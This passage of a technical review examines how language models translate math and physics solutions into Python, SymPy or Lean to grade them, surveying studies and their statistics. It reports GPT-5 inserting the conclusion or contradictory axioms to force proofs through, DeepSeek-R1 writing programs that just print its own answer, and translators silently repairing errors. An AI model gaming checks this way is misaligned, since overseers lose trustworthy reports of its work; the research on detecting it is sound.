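It is less clear that the length of the numbers causes the errors. In one question that Yang and colleagues used, Samantha pays for a washer and for dryer time at a laundromat. When a washer cost $50, Llama 3.1 70B multiplied the price by the number of loads, but when it cost $5,274, the model treated the price as a one-time payment. It made reasoning errors in 48 of 1,000 variants with small numbers and 855 of 1,000 with large ones. But $5,274 is a plausible price for buying a washing machine and an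 absurd one for using it once, so the model may have misread the question because the story was unrealistic. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some of their variants are unrealistic, but concluded from a sample that this mostly did no harm. The same doubt applies to GSM-Ranges, which includes women who are millions of years old.

Shrestha and colleagues divided each level into 50 sets, each with one variant of every question, and based their confidence intervals on how much the sets differed. None of the intervals for logical errors exceeds 0.9 points, but they only measure how much the result would change with new numbers in the same 100 questions. The result could change several times as much with 100 new questions.

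*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) made this point about GSM-Symbolic, an earlier dataset that also has 50 variants of each of 100 GSM8K questions. After accounting for differences in difficulty between questions, the paper found that only 8 of 20 models scored significantly differently on the variants than on the originals. This weakens a secondary claim about GSM-Ranges. Gemma made logical errors on 18 of the 100 original questions but on 24.3% of the variants with similar numbers, and Shrestha and colleagues take such gaps as a possible sign that some models had memorized GSM8K. The evidence for this is weak, because there are only 100 originals and Llama and Phi did slightly better on the variants. The rise in logical errors from the lowest level to the highest is better supported, because both levels use the same questions and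 eight of the nine solvers showed it.

Shrestha and colleagues ran two further experiments to find where the errors come from. In the first, they let four of the solvers try each of 100 problems up to 48 times, with some randomness, and counted the problems for which at least one attempt had a sound plan. With one attempt, Gemma had a sound plan for 74 problems at the lowest level and 59 at the highest. With 48 attempts, the counts rose to 92 and 94. So the solver could usually find the right plan but often failed to pick it in a single attempt. The count is generous, though, since one repaired translation among 48 is enough to credit a problem.

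In the second test, Shrestha and colleagues took the individual calculations that solvers had got wrong at the two lowest levels and asked for each again on its own. Gemma repeated only 15 of its 134 errors from the lowest level. They conclude that models calculate worse inside a word problem than outside one. The test exaggerates the difference because it re-asks only the calculations that solvers got wrong. A solver that makes occasional errors will do better on a second try in any new wording, so a fair comparison would also re-ask the calculations it got right.

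### Newer solvers and newer translators

All nine solvers date from 2024 or earlier, and most are small, so the percentages in the table don't describe current models. The distinction between logical and non-logical errors still applies to them. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that every leading model it tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, got worse at addition as the numbers got longer. The models usually went wrong by misaligning the digits or mishandling a carry.

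*EngTrace* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models, now including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 mini, on engineering problems without tools. Engineers who examined the wrong answers traced most of them to calculation slips. However, the best models gave few wrong answers, with Claude Sonnet 5 scoring 98.7%.

More important for the translator, newer models still repair some mistakes they are asked to copy. In *DiploMat*, Kawakatsu and Ishiyama (2026) asked models to transcribe false handwritten equations such as 37 × 9 = 533, and counted how often the models wrote the correct 333. A misreading can produce the correct digit by accident, so the researchers estimated how often this happened from each model's other mistakes. GPT-6 Luna made 31 repairs, compared with about 4 expected by accident. Claude Opus 5.5 made 11, compared with 1.6 expected, though the 11 were only 1.2% of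 its readings. Nine of ten open models also made well over the expected number. Many of them could read the altered digit correctly when asked for it alone, and changed it only when they wrote out the whole equation.

When the open models received the same equations as typed text, they repaired at most 0.7% of them. This is encouraging because translation graders normally work from typed text. The rate for translation could still be a good deal higher, because a translator has to interpret each sentence of a solution before writing code, while copying symbols requires little interpretation. No published study appears to have repeated the GSM-Ranges check with a 2026 model as translator.

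Ross and Andreas (2025), in *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, point out that most research on reasoning tries to make models more correct, and that imitating wrong reasoning needs its own methods. They generated examples that pair misconceptions with wrong answers consistent with them, and models trained on these examples became better at giving the answer that a student with a particular misconception would give. A translator trained this way might be less likely to correct Solution B, but that is untested.

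Another way to enforce faithfulness is to run the code. In their work on visual puzzles, LeGris and colleagues keep a program only if it reproduces the wrong answer that a person gave, and they mention mathematical errors as a possible next use. The rule works well for Solution B, because it keeps the faithful program, which returns the solver's $2,925, and rejects the repaired one, which returns $7,425. But it backfires for Solution A. The faithful program returns $7,425, which isn't what the solver wrote, so the rule would reject that program in favour of one with 485 typed in.

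The rule therefore suits only solutions without slips, and a grader can look for slips separately. Gull and colleagues use ordinary software to recompute every calculation shown in a solution from the numbers printed beside it. Experts reviewed 189 of the errors it flagged and confirmed 171. The software would flag 33 × 15 = 485 in Solution A. It would flag nothing in Solution B, and if B's solver also copied every number correctly, a faithful program has to return $2,925. A program that returns anything else needs to be rechecked before the grader records a verdict.

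## Checking intermediate steps one at a time

Running a whole solution as one program produces one output and one verdict. For Solution A, the verdict is a non-logical error, but it doesn't show which multiplication went wrong. The grader can find that multiplication by testing each claim in order and reporting the first one that fails.

### Turning sentences into assertions

The translator first splits the solution into steps and notes which earlier results each one uses. Solution A has three steps.

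| Step | Claim | Uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 5 + 8 = 33 classes | Numbers in the problem |
| 2 | 33 × 15 = 485 students | Step 1 |
| 3 | 485 × 15 = $7,275 | Step 2 |

Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built *Safe*, a system that tries to prove each step of a solution. They found that splitting solutions at full stops and line breaks left too many fragments and could cut a decimal number in two, so they use a language model to do the splitting. They instruct it to keep all of the text, even when the solution is wrong. A builder can check that it did by joining the pieces and comparing them with the original.

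Next, the translator turns each claim into an assertion, a line of code that compares the claim's calculation with the solver's result and comes out true or false. A local check uses the numbers the solver wrote as inputs to the calculation, while an accumulated check uses the values the program computed for earlier steps.

```python
# Solution A, local checks
print(5 * 5 + 8 == 33)       # prints True
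print(33 * 15 == 485)        # prints False
print(485 * 15 == 7275)      # prints True

# Solution A, accumulated checks
classes = 5 * 5 + 8
students = classes * 15
income = students * 15
print(classes == 33)         # prints True
print(students == 485)       # prints False
print(income == 7275)        # prints False
```

Step 2 fails both checks. Step 3 passes the local check, because 485 × 15 is 7,275, but fails the accumulated check, because the program has carried forward 495 students. Solution A therefore has one error by the local count and two by the accumulated count. The local count is better for a teacher giving partial credit, since it doesn't penalize the solver twice for one mistake. If someone plans to reuse the intermediate results, the accumulated check is more useful because it marks every value that the mistake made wrong.

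Both checks always find the same first error. Until a step fails, every number the solver wrote equals the number the program computed, so the two checks have the same inputs. Someone building a grader who only needs the first error can use whichever check is easier to write.

After the first error, the accumulated check can also be more lenient than the local one. Suppose the solver writes 485 students but still answers $7,425. The last step fails the local check but passes the accumulated one, which suggests that the 485 is a typo or the answer came from somewhere else. Final-answer matching would pass this solution, and an LLM judge might too, but both step checks reject the 485.

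Code that checks individual steps must include the solver's results, but the GSM-Ranges prompt forbids including them. Anyone who wants both kinds of verdict should therefore ask the model for two pieces of code.

Every assertion passes in Solution B, whichever inputs the check uses, because 5 + 8 is 13, 13 × 15 is 195, and 195 × 15 is 2,925. The error is in what the 13 stands for, which arithmetic assertions don't test. They also miss a forgotten step, since it leaves no claim to test. Someone could add an assertion that the number of classes equals five times the weekday figure plus the Saturday figure, but to write it they would have to work out the right plan from the problem. Step checks therefore complement the comparison with the reference answer but can't replace it. If every step passes and the program's output doesn't match the reference answer, either the plan or the translation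 is wrong.

### How much to put in one step

A late step in a solution may use a result from the first sentence. In *Graph of Verification*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore draw the steps as a graph, with an arrow from each step to the steps that use it. They check each step after everything it depends on and stop at the first failure. A language model makes each check and no code runs, so their experiments measure the effect of splitting a solution into steps by itself.

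One experiment asks a model to check a triangle of sums. The triangle starts with a row of four-digit numbers, and each pair of neighbours is added to make the next row until one number is left. Half the triangles contain a sum with one wrong digit. The F1 score combines the share of correct triangles the model passes with the share of faulty ones in which it finds the first error. When Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, read the whole working at once, its score fell from 99.6 for a starting row of two numbers to 49.5 for a row of eight, which takes 28 additions. When it checked one addition at a time, it still scored 98.1 on the row of eight. A code interpreter would get all these sums right, but the result suggests that judges miss miscalculations partly because they have too much to read at once.

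Ordinary prose is harder to divide into steps. Fang and colleagues also used ProcessBench, a collection of model-written mathematics solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step. They checked these solutions one paragraph at a time, showing the model all the paragraphs it had already approved. On 1,000 solutions to competition problems, Qwen2.5-72B found the first error in 64.4% of the faulty solutions, up from 45.3% when it read each solution whole. It passed about 90% of the correct solutions either way. Another method, PARC, shows the model only the earlier statements that each step needs, and it found 53.9% of the errors. Fang and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the extra task of picking out those statements, which a language model often gets wrong. A grader that runs code has less of this problem because every earlier variable stays available to later lines, though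 the translator still has to choose the right one.

More checks also mean more chances of a false alarm. If each check wrongly rejects a sound step with probability *f*, independently of the others, a correct solution with *n* steps passes every check with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With a 2% false-alarm rate and eight steps, that is about 85%. On olympiad problems, Llama 3.3 70B passed 90.0% of correct solutions when it read them whole but only 64.6% when it checked them paragraph by paragraph. However, checking by paragraph found the first error in 57.0% of faulty solutions, up from 30.9% when it read them whole. Small steps suit a grader whose checks are very reliable, as exact arithmetic is, while a grader that has to interpret prose is better suited to larger steps.

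### Checking physics derivations with SymPy

Steps in advanced physics are harder to check than Judy's sums because most of them manipulate symbols. The same eight researchers have twice tried checking steps on TPBench, their set of 57 theoretical physics problems ranging from undergraduate exercises to research problems.

In *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)*, Chung, Gao and colleagues (2025) first tried this by telling models to break their calculations into small steps and check each one in SymPy as they went. This caught a few mistakes on easy problems, but more often it disrupted the reasoning and made the results worse, though the paper gives no figures. On hard problems, the models struggled to find steps that SymPy could check. They could use the software itself. When one awkward series expansion was set as a separate exercise, o1 and o3-mini kept getting it wrong, but models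 wrote correct code for it once the prompt told them to use SymPy.

In the second case, the checking began only after the solver had finished. *Test-time Scaling Techniques in Theoretical Physics* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to pick the best of 50 attempts at a problem without knowing the answer. Each attempt ends in a formula, which the solver also writes as a Python function. Ordinary software runs all the functions on five test inputs, groups the attempts whose outputs match, and keeps one from each group.

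A checking agent, which is the solver's own model with different instructions, then divides the derivation in each remaining attempt into numbered steps. It writes a SymPy script for each calculation, runs it, and compares the output with what the solver wrote. If the script crashes, the agent rewrites it. It then checks whether the logic holds together and gives the attempt a 0 or a 1. It repeats the procedure several times and averages the scores. If several attempts finish within 0.05 of the top score, the model compares them in pairs, and the attempt that wins the most comparisons becomes the answer.

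The table converts the published percentages into numbers of problems solved. AIME is the American competition mentioned earlier, and the table includes only its harder problems. "Self-grading" means that the model read each attempt and voted on whether it was right, without running code.

| Solver and problems | Problems | Single attempt (average) | Self-grading | Majority vote | SymPy checker | At least one of 50 right |
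|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, graduate | 14 | 8.9 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, research | 11 | 3.2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| o4-mini, graduate | 14 | 7.4 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| o4-mini, research | 11 | 2.3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, easy graduate | 11 | 5.8 | 2 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, graduate | 14 | 1.8 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, research | 11 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
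| Gemini 2.5, AIME | 20 | 14.3 | 12 | 16 | 16 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0, AIME | 20 | 2.3 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

The SymPy checker did at least as well as self-grading in every row, and often much better. Its advantage over majority voting, which picks the most common answer, is less certain. It was ahead in five rows, tied in three and behind in one, and its largest lead was three problems. Gao and colleagues emphasize the gain on research problems with Gemini 2.5 Pro, from an average of 29.3% for a single attempt to 54.5% with the checker. That is a gain of about three problems out of eleven, and majority voting alone gains about one. The checker probably helps, but these samples are too small to estimate how much.

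It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from running code. The SymPy agent reads each attempt step by step, while in self-grading the model is prompted only for a verdict on the whole attempt. Gao and colleagues credit both the step-by-step reading and the scripts. To separate the two effects, they would need to give the agent the same step-by-step instructions without SymPy.

On the graduate and research problems, the agent divided each solution into 8.2 steps on average, ran a script for 83% of the steps, and judged 88% of the steps correct. The 88% doesn't measure how often the agent's judgments were right. Gao and colleagues mention a comparison with manual grading but give no figures.

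The agent needed a tie-break on 31% of problems. The tied attempts give different outputs on the same inputs, so at most one of them can be right. On those problems, then, the step checks rated a wrong solution about as highly as any other. The pairwise comparison used to break ties doesn't reliably pick out a correct attempt, because its success rate in the self-grading experiments was close to chance.

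SymPy cannot handle some physics at all. It works for ordinary algebra, standard derivatives and integrals, and residues (a tool for integrals over complex numbers), but only for some approximations and limits. It has no general way to express the tensor calculus of general relativity or the path integrals of quantum field theory. When a correct solution used such methods, the agent sometimes called the steps unverifiable and marked the solution down. Such steps should get the "undecided" verdict.

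### What the agent's scripts actually tested

Gao and colleagues publish two of the agent's reports in full. One concerns the clustering of galaxies' dark-matter halos. The solver had to integrate over part of a bell curve with standard deviation σ and wrote σ² where the answer has σ. The agent found the mistake by computing the integral in a script, and it found a similar mistake later with another script. The step right after the faulty integral combined it with other terms, and the agent passed that step because it tested it with the solver's own faulty value. Because the checks are local, six of the eight steps passed in a solution whose result is wrong.

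One of those six passes looks like a mistake by the agent. In the last step, the solver should have replaced erfc(−*y*) with 1 + erf(*y*), but the printed solution has 1 + erfc(*y*), which is a different function. The agent's script used erf, so its output can't have matched the solver's formula, yet the agent recorded a match. Unless this is a misprint, the script's computation was sound, and the error came from having a language model compare the results. Having SymPy subtract one expression from the other would be safer, as it can for final answers.

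The other report concerns particle creation in an expanding universe. For one step, the agent wrote its reasoning as comments in a script with no working code, so nothing ran. For the decisive step, it typed in the value of an integral instead of computing it, and used SymPy only to extract the imaginary part. The solver had written −√(*k*² − *m*²*a*²)/*H*. The output shown under the script has an extra *a* in the denominator, so the agent marked the step wrong. But multiplying out the typed-in formula by hand gives what the solver wrote. The solver does seem to have lost a factor of *a*, but the script as printed doesn't show that.

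Some of the 83% of steps that had a script therefore weren't really tested. A builder can look for empty checks by changing the solver's claimed value and running the script again. If the altered value still passes, the script isn't testing it.

### Proving each step in Lean

SymPy can recompute an integral, but many steps are claims rather than calculations. For example, a step might be that a fraction's denominator is zero if and only if *x* = −4. Testing sample values can't prove that. Liu and colleagues built Safe to check such steps with Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify.

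In Safe, GPT-4o reads the problem, the earlier steps and the current step, and writes a theorem in Lean. Facts already available become the theorem's premises and the step's claim becomes its conclusion. Lean confirms that the theorem is grammatical, and GPT-4o gets up to three tries. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a language model trained to write Lean proofs, then makes up to 16 attempts at a proof, and Lean checks each one. Every step ends in one of four states:

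- **No check needed**, for steps that only restate or summarize. The prompt excludes all numerical work from this category, however simple it looks.
- **Failed formalization**, when GPT-4o produces no valid theorem. Lean is awkward for geometry and some counting arguments, so this often says more about the subject than about the step.
- **Proved.**
- **Not proved**, which can mean that the step is wrong, that GPT-4o wrote the wrong theorem for a sound step, or that the prover ran out of attempts.

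A proof certifies the theorem, and the translator wrote the theorem. Here is how Solution B's opening step might look in Lean:

```lean
theorem step_one (weekday saturday classes : ℕ)
    (h₁ : weekday = 5) (h₂ : saturday = 8)
    (h₃ : classes = weekday + saturday) :
    classes = 13 := by omega
```

Lean accepts this proof. The theorem assumes Solution B's mistake as the premise `h₃`, so the proof shows only that 5 + 8 is 13. If GPT-4o instead took the premise from the problem and wrote `5 * weekday + saturday`, the conclusion would be impossible to prove and the step would fail. The verdict depends on where the translator takes the premise from, which Lean has no part in choosing. A translator may also invent a premise that neither the solver nor the problem supplied.

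Liu and colleagues ran the system on 43,652 steps from Llama 3.1's solutions to competition problems. GPT-4o produced a valid theorem for 30,809 of them, and the prover proved 25,017 of those. GPT-4o mini compared each theorem with the step it came from and rated 18.6% of the matches poor. Those theorems may not express what the solver claimed, although the 18.6% estimate also comes from a language model.

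A step's state is only weakly related to whether the solution is right. Of the steps with a proof, 56.7% came from solutions with a correct final answer, compared with 40.4% of the steps without a proof. The relationship is weak partly because a wrong solution can contain many sound steps. But rejecting every solution with an unproved step would also discard many that reached the correct answer.

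Liu and colleagues therefore feed the sequence of states to a small neural network rather than rejecting solutions outright. The network was trained on about 2,000 solutions with known outcomes to predict whether a solution's answer is right. Its input includes the number of steps as well as their states, so some of its accuracy may come from detecting long solutions. The researchers then combine the network's score with one from a process reward model, a language model trained to estimate from each step whether the solution is likely to reach the right answer.

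In tests, the system picked the best of five solutions to each problem. On 500 competition problems, Llama 3.1 got 49.1% right with a single attempt. Picking by the Lean states alone gave 55.1%, picking by the best process reward model gave 58.1%, and combining the two gave 60.0%. At least one of the five solutions was right for 70.8% of the problems. Across four solvers and three datasets, the combination did worse than the best alternative selection method in only one of the twelve cases, by half a point, and its largest lead was 3 points.

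Combining any two scores tends to help, so comparing Safe with a pair of ordinary reward models is more informative. The best pair reached 59.6% for Llama 3.1, only two problems behind Safe. Safe led by more for DeepSeekMath, 52.4% to 50.1%. These are small gains for a method that, even with half as many proof attempts, queries language models roughly four to eight times as often as a process reward model does. GPT-4o and the prover are both old by now, and current models would presumably prove more of the steps, but better provers won't fix a theorem that misstates the step.

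### Graders that have learned to judge steps

Running code can also be too slow. Scientific solutions often query outside databases, for example to find similar proteins, and one check can take minutes. In *Sci-PRM*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a process reward model to predict whether such a step is sound without repeating the call. They ran the tools only to produce the training data. Software marked a step wrong if its tool call crashed, timed out or found nothing. For each remaining step, a language model tried several times to finish the solution from that point, and the step counted as right if enough attempts reached the known answer. A judge model also reviewed the use of tools. No person labelled the steps, and "right" here partly means "likely to lead to the right answer".

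The untrained base model correctly judged 51% of the steps that used molecular biology tools. Letting it run the code raised that to 86% but took an average of 283 seconds, nearly all spent waiting for outside services. Sci-PRM judged 76% correctly in under a second. Zhao and colleagues present this as most of the benefit of execution in a tiny fraction of the time.

The 76% is only slightly better than a grader would score by rejecting every step. The results for random guessing imply that only about 25% of these steps are labeled "right", so rejecting them all would score about 75%. Llama 3.2 11B, a general model with no special training, scored 79% by rejecting nearly everything. On F1, which here measures how well a grader picks out the right steps, Sci-PRM scored 0.54, a small improvement on the base model's 0.48. The 86% from execution is well above 75%, but execution has a built-in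 advantage because any step that crashed was labeled wrong.

These results support the distinction between tests and proxies in *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science. The survey classes a step checked by execution as a test and a step scored by a learned model as a proxy. A proxy may still be the only practical choice when a grader has to score thousands of steps that each take minutes to run.

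A strong general model may be the more serious alternative to step checks. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 as a judge on 200 ProcessBench solutions. The model picked the exact step that people had marked in 85 of the 100 faulty solutions and came within one step in 94. It also passed 97 of the 100 correct ones. It ran no code, but it had a reference derivation to compare each solution with, which a step check doesn't need.

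Weaker judges are less dependable. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested 20 language models on human-labelled steps from tool-using agents and found signs that the models lean towards approving steps. Judges are also better at detecting that a solution contains an error than at locating it, so a builder should measure the two separately. *C2-Faith* (2026) does this by inserting known errors into solutions that already have step labels.

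A fair comparison between step checks and a judge would run both on the same human-labelled solutions and count miscalculations separately from planning errors. Solution B passes every arithmetic assertion, but a judge with a reference derivation could catch its error at the first step, where the derivation has 25 + 8 and the solver has 5 + 8. The interpreter should do better than the judge on the products of seven-digit numbers in GSM-Ranges.

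## How the translation goes wrong and how to notice

Most translation failures produce no error message, so a builder has to test for them to find out how often they happen, and different failures need different tests. The table lists seven failures, assuming a grader like Shrestha and colleagues'. Added premises mostly affect step checks.

| Failure | Usual effect on the verdict | Test that exposes it |
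|---|---|---|
| Repair of the solver's reasoning | A logical error counts as a slip | Plant errors in correct solutions |
| A result copied into the code | A slip counts as a logical error | Scan the code for constants |
| A definite meaning given to vague wording | The solver gets credit for missing work | Translate the code back into prose |
| A mistranslated claim | Either direction | Compare independent translations |
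| An added premise | A faulty step passes | Trace every premise to the solution |
| Code that does not run | A crash counts as a logical error | Run the code outside the model and keep logs |
| Unsound reasoning with the right output | A wrong solution passes | Change the input numbers |

### Repair

The best measurement of repair comes from a university linear algebra course. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates students' proofs into Lean step by step, then shows each translated step back to the student in ordinary words. Experts compared the translations with what 23 students had written and found that 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) were translated unfaithfully, compared with 22 of 117 wrong steps (19%). The translator had instructions to keep the student's meaning even when the student was wrong.

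A builder who tested this translator only on correct solutions would think it about ten times more reliable than it is on wrong ones. The GSM-Ranges grader translates only wrong solutions.

In 12 cases, Guo and colleagues traced the repair to the loop in which the translator revises its code until it compiles. In a typical case, a student forgot to transpose a matrix (swap its rows and columns) and so multiplied two matrices with incompatible sizes. Lean rejected the statement, the translator tried again with the error message, and the version that finally compiled included the missing transpose.

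Python raises fewer errors than Lean, since it runs both `5 + 8` and `5 * 5 + 8`. But the same problem can occur when a solution uses a quantity without first calculating it. The program stops with an undefined-variable error, and a translator that receives this message may well supply the missing value.

A stronger translator may still correct an error it should preserve. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra Ultra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). Asked to turn this argument into a Lean proof that compiles, the model returned a valid proof with the right factors. This was a single exchange, and the request was impossible to satisfy, because a faithful translation of a false factorization can't compile as a proof.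 But many builders will write a similar prompt without noticing the conflict, so the translator needs a permitted way to report that a step fails.

To measure how often a translator repairs errors, a builder can plant some and check whether they survive translation. Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, made 2,637 small edits to theorems and proofs. Each edit changed a number, flipped a symbol such as + or ≤, or deleted the justification for a step while keeping its result. For example, where a proof goes from 2x + 3 = 17 to 2x = 14, an edit might change the 14 to 16. A faithful translation would keep the 16 rather than restore the 14. All seven models they tested often restored the original. Four of the seven are small models trained to find proofs rather than to translate them, so the result probably overstates the problem for a good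 general model.

To test a translation grader, the builder should take two copies of a correct solution, plant a planning error like B's in one and a miscalculation like A's in the other, and carry each wrong number through the later lines so that each copy is consistent. The builder can then predict what the program will return for each copy if the translation is faithful, and what it will return if the translator repaired the plan or copied the wrong result. Outputs that match neither prediction should be counted separately, because otherwise a translator that produces nonsense could look faithful.

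A solution with a planted error may contain more hints about the correction than a naturally wrong one, because the rest of it was written for the right plan. The repair rate on planted errors may therefore be somewhat higher than the rate on natural ones.

### Copied results

The translator may copy a wrong constant from the solution into the program. When the grader compares the program's output with the correct answer, this can make a slip look like a logical error. Copying can instead hide errors if the grader compares the output with the solver's own answer, because a program that just returns that answer will always match it.

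The translator may also solve the problem itself and write its own result into the code. In *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025) asked models to write programs that would find a schedule or solve a logic puzzle. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes worked out a travel plan in its reasoning and then wrote a program that only printed the plan. The researchers read 160 reasoning traces from two models and found that fewer than half of DeepSeek-R1's and fewer than three quarters of Qwen3's were mainly about writing code. If a translator does this while grading, its program will tend to print the reference answer regardless of what is in the solution, and the grader will then misclassify logical errors as slips.

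Answers also leak into translations of problem statements. *Sage* (2026), a system that writes Lean versions of olympiad problems, cut the leak rate from 70.9% to 2.7%, partly by checking each translation's meaning as well as whether it compiles.

Ordinary software can find most copied constants. This function lists every number in a program that doesn't appear in the problem:

```python
import ast

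def unexplained(code, given):
    found = {n.value for n in ast.walk(ast.parse(code))
             if isinstance(n, ast.Constant)
             and isinstance(n.value, (int, float))}
    return found - given

code = "students = 485\nincome = students * 15"
print(unexplained(code, {5, 8, 15, 1}))     # prints {485}
```

Some of the numbers the scan lists will be harmless, such as the 7 in a conversion from weeks to days or the 100 in a percentage. The translator also has to type in 20 if the solver writes only "20 weekday classes". A listed number is therefore only a reason to look at the program. The scan misses a copied result that happens to equal a number in the problem. It also can't detect repair, since the extra 5 in `5 * 5 + 8` looks like a number Judy's problem supplies. It doesn't suit the assertions in a step check, because they have to contain the solver's results.

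### Vague wording

The other main cause of unfaithful translations in Guo and colleagues' course was vague or trivial wording. Code has to be precise even where the solution isn't, and the translator turned such wording into a stronger claim than the student seemed to have made. One student argued loosely that it is "strictly better to allocate more weight to the largest eigenvalue". The tool returned precise statements about the weights and a condition on their total, and the student said this made the proof more robust.

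When the translator supplies precision that a solution lacks, it is doing good tutoring, and in nine rounds of revision this helped students make progress. It would be a mistake in a grader, because the solver would get credit for the translator's precision.

Vagueness can also count against the solver. Students sometimes introduced new variables without giving their types or sizes, as mathematicians do when the context makes them obvious. For example, if a student writes P = UΣV without saying that the letters are matrices, the translator may declare them as ordinary numbers, which makes a valid step fail.

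Translating the code back into prose makes these choices visible. In Guo and colleagues' tool, the model that does this is given only the Lean code and any error message. It can't copy wording from the student's proof, so a change of meaning may show up. Students' judgments matched the experts' on 83% of the unfaithful steps. They missed three unfaithful translations, usually because the tool had proved the altered claim and marked the step green, and the students looked at the failed steps first. Someone reviewing a grader's results should therefore read some of the passing ones too. The students also had an advantage over such a reviewer, because they knew what they had meant.

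*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) uses round trips to measure how well models translate in general, but doesn't treat a successful one as a guarantee that any particular translation is faithful. This caution is sensible. If the translator repairs Solution B and a second model describes the code as "five classes on each of five weekdays, plus eight", a reader who knows the problem may well accept the description without noticing the repair.

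### Mistranslated claims and added premises

When the translator writes the assumptions as well as the claim, it can make almost anything provable. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, tested whether models exploit this. Each of their 303 logic problems had premises in English and a conclusion that might follow from them, contradict them or do neither. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 had to write the premises in Lean as axioms, which are statements Lean accepts without proof, then write the conclusion as a theorem and try to prove it or its negation. If the code didn't compile, the model received the error message and could try again, for up to three attempts in total.

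Kim and colleagues define formalization gaming as an unfaithful translation that allows a proof that a faithful translation would not have allowed. The definition concerns the result, so it doesn't require intent to cheat.

In the first set of experiments, the model wrote everything in a single pass. In one version, it could choose its answer. In another, it had to prove a specified answer or report failure, and it attempted each problem twice, once with "true" as the target and once with "false". A faithful translation of consistent premises can support at most one of the two. A third version added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough.

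Between 87% and 99% of the outputs compiled, depending on the model and condition. There was little sign of gaming. When given a specified answer, the models reported failure in 40–76% of cases, as an honest translator often should when half of those answers are wrong. Across all three conditions, 124 compiled proofs reached a wrong definite answer, and a judge model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the translation faithful in 95 of them. The hint may have made the translations somewhat less faithful, since 17 of 49 wrong proofs had unfaithful translations with it, compared with 12 of 75 without it.

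The second set of experiments split the work between two calls. The first wrote the axioms and the theorem. The second received these along with the original English and was told to write the proof and change nothing else. Both models tested became less accurate, even though this split ought to be safer, and they failed in different ways.

GPT-5 added axioms during the proof stage in 107 of 909 runs. Kim and colleagues analysed 105 of these cases:

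| What GPT-5 added | Cases |
|---|---|
| The conclusion itself | 59 |
| Common knowledge missing from the premises | 17 |
| An invented fact | 13 |
| A statement that contradicts the premises | 12 |
| Other unfaithful changes | 2 |
| Nothing unfaithful | 2 |

Adding a contradiction as an axiom helps a prover as much as adding the conclusion itself, because anything follows from a contradiction. On problems where GPT-5 added axioms in some runs but not in others, the runs with additions took 2.06 attempts on average, and the others took 1.31. It seems to have added axioms mostly after failing to find a proof without them. A program can easily catch these additions by comparing the axioms before and after the proof stage.

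DeepSeek-R1 made its mistakes in the first stage and changed almost nothing in the second. In one problem, the premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the question is whether it won the most at the last summer Olympics. A proof has to connect the place with the event. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the premise as a statement about the event, which made it identical to the conclusion, so the proof was trivial. Its reasoning included the remark that this reading "would make the theorem trivial". The final answer, true, was correct, and both stages agreed, so none of the checks flagged the error. On the same problem, GPT-5 kept the place and the event apart, failed to find a proof, and added the conclusion as an axiom, but still reported "uncertain".

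The judge also missed some mistranslations. In a single-pass run, DeepSeek-R1 turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max adores, and the judge rated this faithful. When Kim and colleagues checked 50 of the judge's verdicts by hand, they found six missed errors and some false alarms. The finding that models don't systematically game a single pass therefore applies only to gaming that these checks can detect. Nobody knows how often DeepSeek-R1 made consistent mistakes like the one about the medals.

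These models were translating problems, whereas a translation grader has to translate flawed solutions. This weakens the reassuring half of the result, because a model that translates a logic problem faithfully can usually also complete the task. Kim and colleagues didn't test whether a model stays faithful when that means writing a program with a wrong answer. The less reassuring half applies better to graders, since a high compile rate is no evidence of faithfulness in either setting. Translations that needed several attempts deserve inspection first. Comparing stages will catch a change made after the first translation but not a mistake in it.

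In *FormaTheoria* (2026), a project to put a large body of group theory into Lean, the translator once added a theorem's conclusions to its assumptions. This made the proof trivial, and the mistake was noticed only because later arguments couldn't use the theorem. A grader rarely builds on the steps it has checked, so it wouldn't notice such a mistake this way. It can instead require the translator to quote the words in the solution or problem that support each premise, and ordinary software can confirm that the quoted words exist. It can also try to prove the negation of each claim. If it can prove both a claim and its negation, the premises contradict each other.

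Mistranslations are often mundane. Amonkar and colleagues examined 80 programs and found that 95% of Qwen3's errors of meaning were wrongly defined constraints, such as a meeting time of 9:16 instead of 9:18. The programs ran without raising an error. In *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026), the translator sometimes left out a condition that an earlier step had established. In a grader that compares numbers, such a mistake usually produces an output that matches neither the reference answer nor the solver's, which inflates the count of logical errors. In a step check, it can also lower that count, as in the medals example.

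Even very careful work contains such mismatches. OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations bounds one quantity using four extra derivatives, but Bastounis and colleagues found that the closest Lean theorem needs five. That theorem is weaker than the bound in the paper, so it can't confirm that bound. The Lean proof still establishes the main result, and Bastounis and colleagues don't say the paper's bound is wrong.

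### Code that does not run, and code that nobody ran

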